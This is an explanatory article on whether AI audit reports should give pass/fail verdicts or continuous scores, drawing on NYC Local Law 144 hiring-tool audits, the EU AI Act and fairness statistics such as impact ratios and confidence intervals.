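# Pass, Fail or Inconclusive Verdicts versus Continuous Scores in AI Audit Reports

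## What an AI audit measures and what its report can say

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system against stated criteria, normally by someone other than the team that built it. The auditor collects evidence (the system's past decisions, its answers to test questions, internal documents, interviews with staff), compares it with the criteria and writes a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into evaluation, which measures some property of a system or the company that runs it, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. The paper covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but auditors also examine narrower tools that screen job applicants, approve loans or price insurance.

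An audit report can give its result as a score or a verdict. A score is a measured value on a continuous scale, such as an error rate. A verdict states that the system passed, that it failed, or that the evidence was inconclusive. To turn a score into a verdict, the auditor needs a threshold, a value the score must reach or must not exceed, and a decision rule for reaching a verdict from the score and its uncertainty. Ideally, the auditor sets the decision rule before seeing the data.

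No common standard sets which form a report should take. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of the field, found that audits "remain poorly defined". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even New York City's rules on hiring tools, which require an audit, leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Who commissions an audit and who reads it

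The New York law, Local Law 144, is a useful case because it makes companies publish their audit results. Employers in the city may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must post a summary of the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The legal duty falls on the employer, though the vendor that built the tool may arrange the audit. Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-300 Definitions*, an auditor is not independent if it helped build or use the tool, or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

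Readers want different things from an audit report. A regulator wants to know whether the company obeyed the law, an employer choosing a tool wants to compare products, a job applicant wants to know whether the tool will treat her fairly, and the developer wants to know what to fix. Brundage and colleagues also list investors, insurers and company boards. Because several of these parties may share responsibility for a bad outcome, the Royal Statistical Society's *Regulating AI* calls evidence about how systems behave critical for oversight. Regulators sometimes misread reports, though. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review in which the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate.

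### Measuring a gap between two groups

Suppose a hiring tool screens 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and selects 150 from A and 130 from B. The selection rates are 30% and 26%. The statistical parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, here 4 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, here 26/30, or 0.87. The Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* require auditors to compute this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact, and this tool's ratio is above that threshold.

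The gap and the ratio can lead to different verdicts. A tool that selects 90% of one group and 78% of another also has an impact ratio of 0.87, but its gap is 12 points. A regulator who set the tolerance (the largest gap allowed) at 5 points would accept the tool with the 4-point gap and reject this one, while both would pass under the four-fifths rule.

The equal opportunity gap, unlike those two numbers, depends on whether the tool picked the right people. It is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions among people who merit one. Suppose 200 of A's applicants and 160 of B's can do the job, and in both groups the tool selects 60% of the able applicants and 10% of the rest. It then selects 150 people from A and 130 from B, as before, but the equal opportunity gap is zero.

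A model can do well on one fairness measure and badly on another. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and constrained it to give men and women that prediction at similar rates. On one dataset, the difference between those rates (the statistical parity gap) was 0.4 percentage points. Among people who did earn more than $50,000, the gap was 32 points.

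New York City asks for the impact ratio partly because an auditor can't compute an equal opportunity gap without knowing which applicants deserved to be selected, and employers rarely learn that about the people they rejected. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) accepts this reason but warns that equal impact ratios do not show that a tool judges qualifications accurately.

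The auditor also has to decide which applicants to count together. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million real applications processed by one vendor, pymetrics, whose software scores candidates on how they play short online games. Across all applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Analyzing each position separately, as US guidelines do, the study found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions.

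For general-purpose models, the score is more often the accuracy or error rate on a set of test tasks. In tests of dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, the bar may be a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The statistical problems are much the same.

### Sampling error, intervals and tests

The 1,000 applicants in the example are a sample, used to estimate how the tool treats everyone it will ever screen. A different 1,000 people would have produced slightly different rates. This chance variation, called sampling error, is largest in small groups. In a sample table in the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, just under four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90.

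A confidence interval measures this uncertainty. It is a range computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the hiring tool, the 95% interval around the impact ratio of 0.87 runs from about 0.71 to 1.06. The data are therefore consistent with a tool that breaches the four-fifths rule and with one that slightly favours group B. Accuracy scores need intervals too. A working draft by the auditing company Eticas gives the example of a model that answers 94% of questions correctly. The interval runs from roughly 84% to 98% if the test has 50 questions, and from 93% to 95% if it has 5,000.

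A significance test asks something narrower. It presumes that there is no difference between the groups and flags one only when the data would be unlikely without it. Bommasani and colleagues use a common version, which divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce. For the hiring tool:

z = (0.30 − 0.26) / √(0.28 × 0.72 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 1.41

Here 0.28 is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention the test flags a difference when z reaches 1.96, a value that chance alone would reach, in one direction or the other, about 5% of the time. At 1.41 it flags nothing. With 5,000 applicants per group and the same two selection rates, z would be 4.45 and the test would flag the difference at once, although the gap has not changed by a hair. A result that is not significant may only mean that the sample was small. (An equivalence test reverses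 the presumption and passes a system only when the data show that the gap is within tolerance.)

None of these calculations account for data the auditor never had. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for job candidates published with the auditor's report, rests on 157,198 applicants whose race or ethnicity was known. It was unknown for another 317,513. Such gaps are common. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 published New York audits and found that 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants. They then calculated how low each group's impact ratio could fall if all the applicants with missing data belonged to that group, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They concede that this assumption is unlikely to hold.

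### One finding in four forms

An auditor could report the hiring tool's result in any of these ways:

- Impact ratio: 0.87.
- Impact ratio: 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.06).
- Pass: the impact ratio is at least 0.80.
- Fairness grade: B.

A reader can use a bare score to see the size of the disparity, compare it with another tool's and apply any threshold. The score alone does not show how far to trust it, or whether 0.87 is acceptable. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) takes this form, with counts, selection rates and impact ratios but no interval or verdict. Its lowest ratio is 0.81, for Asian applicants. The counts run to tens of thousands of applications, and a reader who knows some statistics can use them to calculate an interval of roughly 0.804 to 0.826. PwC's 0.81 is therefore much better evidence of clearing the four-fifths threshold than the 0.87 in the example,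 though a reader could not tell this from the two ratios alone. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) warns more generally that a single accuracy figure without a measure of uncertainty can mislead.

The interval fixes that, but it still doesn't give a decision, and a job applicant who is unfamiliar with confidence intervals may not know what to do with "0.71 to 1.06".

A "pass" is harder to interpret than it seems because it doesn't show how close the tool came to failing or how sure the auditor was. It also may not show what the tool had to do to pass. In the report behind the pymetrics summary, the auditing firm BABL AI gave a PASS in every section, but its criterion on impact ratios only required the vendor, Harver, to explain any below 0.80. None of the published ratios fell below that level. BABL AI also wrote that the audit "did not certify that the model is 'bias-free'",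 yet the summary for candidates concludes that "our tools are fair and unbiased".

A letter grade keeps some sense of degree, but its meaning depends on a conversion the reader cannot see. The working draft of Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026) has the auditor turn each measurement into a severity from 0 to 5 based on its distance from a threshold, then combine the severities into a grade from A to E. A result that clears the threshold by more than a set margin gets 0 or 1, and one inside the margin gets 2 or 3. If a tool's only fairness check scored 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80, the tool would earn an A with a margin of 0.05 but a B or a C with a margin of 0.10.

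An audit report can include both verdicts and continuous scores. The tool in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) generates a report that gives, for each test, the value, its 95% interval, a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if none really existed) and a badge marked PASS, INVESTIGATE or FAIL. Much of the argument in practice is therefore about how prominently a report should display each form.

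### How large is the gap, and was the bar met?

An audit can measure how large a gap between groups is, but it can determine whether the system met a required threshold only if someone has set one, and Local Law 144 does not. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the audits they collected, but those ratios did not put any employer in breach of Local Law 144.

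Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe a case in which a regulator has set a tolerance for the gap in loan approvals. An auditor submits applicant profiles to the lender's system one at a time and observes the decisions. She stops when the evidence supports compliance or violation. If she runs out of queries first, the audit is inconclusive.

A verdict can wrongly pass a system that misses the threshold or fail one that meets it. Neither error is rare in small samples. Suppose an auditor tests 500 people per group, as in the hiring example, and passes any tool whose measured impact ratio is at least 0.80. A tool with a true ratio of 0.78 would pass about 40% of the time, and one with a true ratio of 0.87 would fail about 22% of the time. A larger sample reduces both risks, but with a fixed sample, a stricter rule reduces wrongful passes only by increasing wrongful failures. Pitsiorlas and colleagues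 set their stopping rule with nominal risks of 5% for failing a compliant system and 20% for passing a violating one. Those figures imply that a wrongful failure is the worse mistake, which is a judgment that statistics cannot establish.

### Four positions

People who favour verdicts think an audit should end in a pass or a fail, because its readers have to act and most of them cannot choose a sensible threshold themselves. People who favour scores want the auditor to publish the measurement and its uncertainty, and leave the threshold to whoever has the authority to set it. Others would add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when the data do not show whether the system met the threshold. Supporters of grades and colour bands want a few ordered categories, which a lay reader can understand at a glance and which still separate a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

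## The case for a pass or fail verdict

People who favour verdicts start from the fact that a company with a legal duty about how its AI system behaves has either met that duty or not. An employer can't tell from an impact ratio of 0.83 whether she may keep using a hiring tool. If the auditor won't say, someone who knows less about the tool will have to decide, perhaps the employer herself or the vendor's sales team.

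Many consequences are also all or nothing. A product goes on the market or stays off it. A regulator can scale a fine to the size of a gap between groups, but must first establish that the company owes one. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a plan from the nonprofit Fathom to give AI companies some legal immunity if they prove they follow safety standards. A judge would need to know whether the company qualified, and an error rate alone would not show that.

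Verdicts are also easier for non-statisticians to use. The hiring-software company Eightfold publishes figures for 23 groups of candidates from the audit of a single product. A manager with an afternoon to choose between vendors can use a PASS at the top of the page, but probably can't do much with the 23 rows below it. Supporters of verdicts would rather leave the judgement to the auditor, who, unlike the manager, has seen the evidence.

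### Fixing the rule before the data arrive

Suppose an auditor measures an impact ratio of 0.78. If she has not committed to a decision rule, she can find reasons to excuse the result, such as a small sample or one unusual employer that pulled the average down. The vendor that pays her would welcome those reasons. Some may be good, but she would not have looked for them if the ratio had been 0.82. A rule written down beforehand removes most of that freedom and lets readers see whether she departed from it.

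Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentFairBench* whether language models make different decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients when only the name on the profile changes. With dozens of significance tests, a few will flag a difference by chance, so they planned a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The plan counted every test, but they then noticed that some tests reused the same decisions and left out the duplicates. Four differences survived the correction, compared with six under the original plan. The change was reasonable, and readers can judge it for themselves because the paper reports both numbers.

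Setting a rule early also locks in any mistakes in it. An earlier draft of the same paper compared the spread of scores across six groups of names with the difference between two repeated runs on the same input. The spread was about 2.4 times the difference, which the team interpreted as substantial disparity. But six numbers spread out more than two do by chance, and the expected ratio with no bias is about 2.25. If a regulator had written that comparison into a decision rule, the rule would have kept flagging fair models until someone checked the mathematics.

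### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers (roughly, the companies that develop AI systems) to set test thresholds in advance for "high-risk" systems. These systems, which include tools for hiring and lending, face the Act's strictest testing rules. Before one goes on sale, the European Commission's *Article 9* requires its provider to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

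Article 9 gives no numerical values and does not define "probabilistic threshold". A provider could read the term as a cap on the measured error rate, say 2%, or as a requirement to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. A system that made one error in 100 test cases would meet the cap but not the confidence requirement. Article 9 also requires a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, so a good test result is not enough for a pass.

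The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were missing, so none of this applies yet. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management. Providers preparing for 2027 therefore have to choose their thresholds largely by themselves.

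Conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for checking a system against these requirements, ends in a pass or a fail. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the version with an outside assessor, in which a "notified body" (an organisation approved by national authorities) examines the technical documentation. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It then either issues a certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. If the training data are at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. An assessor with doubts cannot issue an inconclusive verdict and must ask for more evidence or refuse the certificate.

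A certificate has practical consequences. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, it is valid for up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements.

Hiring and lending tools won't need an outside assessor, though. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires "internal control", in which the provider assesses its own product, for every system that the Act lists by use, apart from biometric ones. For now, the vendor of a CV-screening tool will therefore give the European verdict on it, although the Commission has the power to change this later.

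### Proposals in the United States and Britain

Several recent American proposals for outside assessment of AI also call for a verdict, though on different questions. Some want assessors to certify models against specific claims or requirements, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. Under New York's *A. 11636*, a bill on the most advanced models, accredited verifiers would assess whether a large developer complies with its own safety framework.

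IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that draft federal legislation from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would require large developers to undergo audits twice a year. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the draft would ask assessors to verify that a model poses no threat of catastrophic harm. Fathom, which promotes this kind of assessment, adds that Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a model's release if the assessors find an unacceptable risk.

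An auditor can often establish from records whether a developer followed its own framework, but it is much harder to establish whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A plain "pass" on catastrophic risk would express more confidence than the available tests can justify.

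Britain has been less specific. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is, which fits scores as well as verdicts.

### BABL AI's audits of Eightfold

In 2026, BABL AI, the firm that audited the pymetrics games, audited two Eightfold products. The Matching Model rates candidates against a job from 0 to 5 stars, and AI Interviewer interviews candidates and helps assess their answers. Eightfold's summaries of the audits, *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) and *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026), report that each product received a PASS on disparate impact (differences in outcomes between groups), governance and risk assessment, and a PASS overall.

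Both products output scores, not selections, so the audits used a variant of the impact ratio. They divided the share of each group that scored at or above the overall median by the corresponding share for the highest-scoring group.

| | Matching Model | AI Interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Data on sex | 23.8 million real assessments | 1,645 real applicants |
| Data on race | More than 15.4 million real assessments | 1,666 synthetic interviews |
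| Left out, sex unknown | 75.0 million | 1,235 |
| Left out, race unknown | 85.6 million | Not applicable |
| Lowest ratio by sex, race or both | 0.880 | 0.939 (synthetic) |
| Verdict on disparate impact | PASS | PASS |

Sampling error hardly matters for the Matching Model. Its ratio of 0.880 compares 1.6 million assessments of Asian women with 1.2 million of Hispanic women. Eightfold publishes no intervals, but a simple calculation from its figures gives a 95% range of about 0.879 to 0.882. Missing data are a much bigger worry because about 85% of the records had no information on race, and the interval does not account for the possibility that those candidates fared differently.

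AI Interviewer had the opposite problem. Eightfold had too little real data on race, so it instructed a language model to play the candidates, with 12 personas and with names that suggested each group. This kind of test can catch software that reacts to a name. It can't show how the software treats real applicants, whose speech and work histories vary far more than 12 personas do. The numbers are also small. The ratio of 0.939 compares groups of 119 interviews, and a rough interval runs from 0.78 to 1.12, so it includes values below four-fifths. (The comparison between men and women, which used real applicants, is more solid: a ratio of 0.990, with an interval of roughly 0.93 to 1.06.)

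Eightfold prominently discloses the use of synthetic data, but AI Interviewer received the same verdict based on 1,666 simulated interviews as the Matching Model did based on millions of real assessments.

New York's Local Law 144, which prompted both audits, sets no pass mark, and neither summary states the criterion used. Eightfold cites the federal four-fifths rule and stresses that every ratio was above 0.80, which suggests that 0.80 was the mark. But it also says the opinion rests on the audit criteria, which belong to BABL AI's own framework. In the pymetrics audit, BABL AI's criterion would have allowed a ratio below 0.80 if the vendor explained it. If the firm used the same criterion for Eightfold, a PASS did not require every ratio to be above 0.80.

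Fathom argues that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate entities. In these audits, Eightfold built the products and ran the tests, while the auditor supplied the standard. The verdicts could still be correct, but a reader who sees "independently audited" and "PASS" might assume that a public authority set the standard and an outsider ran the tests.

The other two sections suit a verdict better because they have no obvious score to report. On governance, BABL AI checked whether Eightfold had identified who was accountable for bias, defined their duties and ensured they carried them out. On risk assessment, it reviewed the company's risk register, meeting minutes and staff testimony. These are mostly yes-or-no questions. A pass is useful evidence that the company has a process and follows it, but not that the risks are small.

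### When chance moves the ratio

A simple rule, to pass if the measured ratio is at least 0.80, worked for the Matching Model because there was enough data. With less data, the same rule can produce a pass or a fail by chance. Morla and colleagues calculated impact ratios for 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, and one fell below 0.80. It came from a task in which Anthropic's Sonnet model decided which job applicants to advance. The model advanced 50.0% of profiles with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774.

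The test used 24 synthetic profiles, and the model saw each version twice, so those percentages correspond to 24 and 31 approvals out of 48. One more approval for the white male names would have raised the ratio to 0.81 and turned a fail into a pass. The paper treats the figure as a screening result, not a finding about a deployed system. It also notes that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error, which makes it easy to enforce but prone to flagging small samples.

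Yet the result was probably not just noise. The team also ran a randomization test on the scores the model gave each applicant. They shuffled the name labels within each profile thousands of times and counted how often the groups' average scores ended up as far apart as in the real data. For Sonnet this almost never happened. The names seemed to affect its scores, though 48 decisions per group are too few to measure precisely how much they affected its approvals.

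Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each of six groups in the long run, and an auditor samples 50 different people from each. Well over half the time, the lowest selection rate divided by the highest will be below 0.80, although the tool treats all the groups alike. *AgentFairBench* avoids much of this problem by giving every group the same profiles. Audits under the New York law routinely compare more than six groups. Eightfold's compared 14 combinations of sex and race.

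Supporters of verdicts reply that these are faults in the decision rule, and that the auditor should choose a better one. For instance, she could require a minimum sample size, or pass a tool only when the whole confidence interval clears the threshold. This solves the problem of sampling error, but it makes the verdict harder to explain and may make it hard for small companies with little data to pass. A regulator can weigh these drawbacks in advance.

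Whoever writes a better rule must still decide which differences between groups are acceptable, and can't derive the answer from statistics alone. Besides Sonnet's failing result, the randomization test detected an effect of names in three other hiring results, with impact ratios of 0.88, 0.94 and 0.97. All three pass under the four-fifths rule but would fail under a rule that forbade any detectable difference, even though the average scores of the highest and lowest groups in each were less than 3 points apart on a 100-point scale. People who favour verdicts want a regulator to decide once, in public, whether such small but consistent differences are acceptable, so that each vendor doesn't decide after seeing its own results.

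### One word for a near miss and a gross failure

Tools with impact ratios of 0.79 and 0.30 both fail a threshold of 0.80. The first may need only a small adjustment, while the second selects people from one group at less than a third of the rate of another. A tool at 0.81 passes, though it is almost identical to the one at 0.79. The verdict tells a developer very little about what to fix, and a regulator with limited staff can't use it to decide which company to visit first.

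Auditors can easily fix this by printing the score beside the verdict, since they need the score to reach the verdict anyway. Eightfold's summaries do this for disparate impact, giving the number of candidates, the scoring rate and the ratio for every group. Without those figures, an outsider couldn't tell how different the evidence behind the two PASSes was. The figures would be better still with intervals. The overall PASS also needs scores beside it, because a single word for three sections can't show which of them was the weakest.

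Even when a report prints the score, the consequences still jump at the threshold. A tool at 0.801 stays in use, while one at 0.799 may not. Any legal limit has this effect, and people mostly accept it for speed limits and voting ages. A regulator can also keep the verdict and vary what follows from it. Under the AI Act, a notified body can attach conditions to a certificate or restrict it instead of withdrawing it, and a provider that fixes the problem in time can keep its certificate.

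## The case for publishing the score without a verdict

People who favour publishing the score alone argue that the auditor has no authority to add a verdict. She can measure a gap between groups better than almost anyone, but how large a gap to tolerate is a decision for a court, a regulator or a legislature, and the company under audit is usually paying her.

American employment law already roughly separates the score from the verdict. An impact ratio below 0.80 does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal. Bommasani and colleagues explain that it can start an investigation, whose outcome may depend on whether a less discriminatory method would have met the same business need. An auditor who printed FAIL beside a ratio of 0.78 would seem to have answered that question, although she can't answer it from her data.

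Readers also have different standards. An employer might accept 0.80 while a union wants 0.90, and both can use the same published ratio. They can do more if the report also includes the underlying counts. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how far missing data might lower the ratios in New York's audits only because many of those audits gave the number of applicants. They could not have done this with pass or fail verdicts alone.

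A score also shows changes that a verdict can miss. A tool whose impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.81 in a year passes the four-fifths rule both times, but its owner ought to want to know why the ratio fell. Comparing years takes more than a score, however. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13 of them. Some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed. Some new reports also replaced the old ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier figures.

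### Statisticians and Singapore's toolkit

Most statisticians would want more than a bare ratio. In *AI is Statistics*, the Royal Statistical Society urges regulators to require measures of uncertainty, separate results for subgroups, and tests of robustness, meaning how well a system performs when its inputs change. For high-stakes uses, it also wants evidence of how the system performs on data unlike its training data. For example, a hiring tool trained on applications for office jobs may do worse on applications for warehouse jobs, and an average over both could hide the problem. As an example of poor practice, the society cites live facial recognition, where it says claims about accuracy sometimes come without confidence intervals or figures for different demographic groups.

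The society does not object to pass marks, and writes that an evaluation can combine several measurements in one assessment score, "for which statistical tests can provide objective thresholds". This is true only in the sense that a test can show whether a result reliably clears a threshold someone has already chosen.

AI Verify, a testing toolkit that Singapore's government launched in 2022, leaves the pass or fail decision to others. It checks whether a system performs as its developer claims, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that it "Does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". The toolkit could not test generative AI in 2023. The testing framework behind it has covered generative AI since May 2025, according to the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

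The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample written for a fictional lender, shows how this works. The lender's model predicts which applicants will default on a loan. One fairness test compares how often the model's predictions are wrong for two genders, and finds a gap of 0.04 for one predicted outcome and 0.01 for the other. The sample states that the ideal gap is close to zero and recommends no further action if the gap is "considered negligible and acceptable by the Company".

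So the lender, rather than a court or a regulator, sets the pass mark, and it can do so after seeing its result. The sample report also contains judgements. When the toolkit altered the test data to see how well the model held up, accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report describes this drop as large. It includes no comment on the original 50%, although that is no better than tossing a coin.

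### What New York makes employers publish

New York City requires employers to publish audit scores without a verdict. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that followed it, an auditor must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio for tools that select candidates, and a median-based rate and ratio, like those in the Eightfold audits, for tools that score them. The employer must then publish these rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose sex or race is unknown, the source of the data and the date of the audit. The auditor may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and still report the group's size and rate.

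The rules set no minimum ratio. One of their worked examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The ratio for White men is 0.47. The example includes no instructions for the employer, which is consistent with the city's statement that the law requires no specific action on the results.

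An employer with too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit may use artificial test data, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no specific requirements for statistical significance or for the test data. In at least one audit that Gerchick and colleagues read, the auditor had generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios calculated from them provide no information about the tool.

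An employer can be fined for using a tool without an audit, failing to publish the results or failing to notify candidates, but publishing a low ratio, such as 0.33, is not a violation. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, much as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each search. The study counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell candidates about a tool. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Several employers had posted the same report, which left 13 different ones. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below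 0.80.

An employer that posted no report may have violated the law or may have acted legally, a situation for which the researchers coined the term "null compliance." The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, a claim outsiders can't check.

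There are signs that some employers hid bad results. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Auditors also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with nine low ratios out of 386. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic categories. It may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply to the researchers.

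Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and had collected more reports by November 2024, 44 in all, but they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a critical review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The department had examined 32 companies that had published bias audits. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), it found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group.

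Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out such audits. One company may account for several of the potential violations. The sample probably makes employers as a whole look more compliant than they are, because every company in it had at least published an audit.

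The city mostly waited for complaints, which were not easy to make. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, most never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the matter up with the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

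Enforcement may now get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, though this describes the department's work in general. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

### Would a pass mark have helped?

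A minimum ratio would not have closed the gap between one problem and 17. The 17 are evidence of weak enforcement. None of the problems that Timko and Schmidt list is a ratio that was too low, because this law sets no minimum. A department that overlooks an auditor's conflict of interest would still overlook it if the law set one.

The small number of published audits has more to do with employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them. Weak enforcement made that discretion safer to use. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, because nobody knows how many employers in the city use a tool the law covers.

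The missing pass mark may still have discouraged some employers from publishing. *Null Compliance* argues that because the law sets no floor, an employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it, so its lawyers may advise against publishing. This seems right about the lawyers' advice, but a floor alone would not have changed it. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 would have had even more reason not to publish, since doing so would have meant admitting a violation. Employers above the floor might have published more readily if a pass had protected them from lawsuits, but that would have required a separate legal guarantee, which no federal body has offered.

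A pass mark would have made the most difference for employers that did publish. About half of the audits Gerchick and colleagues collected included a ratio below 0.80. If the pass mark had been 0.80, those employers would have had to change the tool, stop using it or argue that the result was due to chance.

### When one ratio covers many jobs

People who favour scores often complain that a verdict hides information, but a score can hide it too. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

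| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.67 (group B) |
| Job 2 | 200 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 0.67 (group A) |
| Both jobs together | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |

Each job has a large disparity, but the pooled ratio is perfect. Pooling can also create a disparity where none exists. If the tool treats both groups alike in every job but one group applies mostly for the most competitive jobs, that group's overall selection rate will be lower.

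Bommasani and colleagues found the first problem in the pymetrics data, which cover 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. When all the applications were pooled, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had published similar pooled results earlier and seen nothing in them that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

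When the study analysed positions separately, it counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 136 | 75 |
| Adverse impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
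| Applications to the positions left after correction | 39,986 | 115,317 |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 26% | 15% |

If the tool had recommended every group at the same rate as the most selected group in each of those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. Grouping positions by occupation didn't reveal much either. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but eight of the 48 positions showed adverse impact after the correction.

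About 60% of applicants in the study did not report their race, and the researchers could not tell whether the people the tool rejected would have done the jobs well. A vendor that scores résumés might also produce a different pattern. But none of these limits affects the central finding that a tool can have a respectable pooled ratio while its results for dozens of positions would attract scrutiny.

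New York's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different types of job. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. An applicant who looks up a prospective employer's ratio may therefore find one based mostly on data from other companies and other jobs.

A verdict on the pooled data would have been equally misleading, since 0.90 is a comfortable pass. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. With 1,746 positions and 14 combinations of sex and race, publishing every score would mean printing more than 24,000 ratios, many of them based on a handful of people. Somebody would have to summarise them, and Bommasani and colleagues did so by using a threshold, counting the positions that fell below 0.80.

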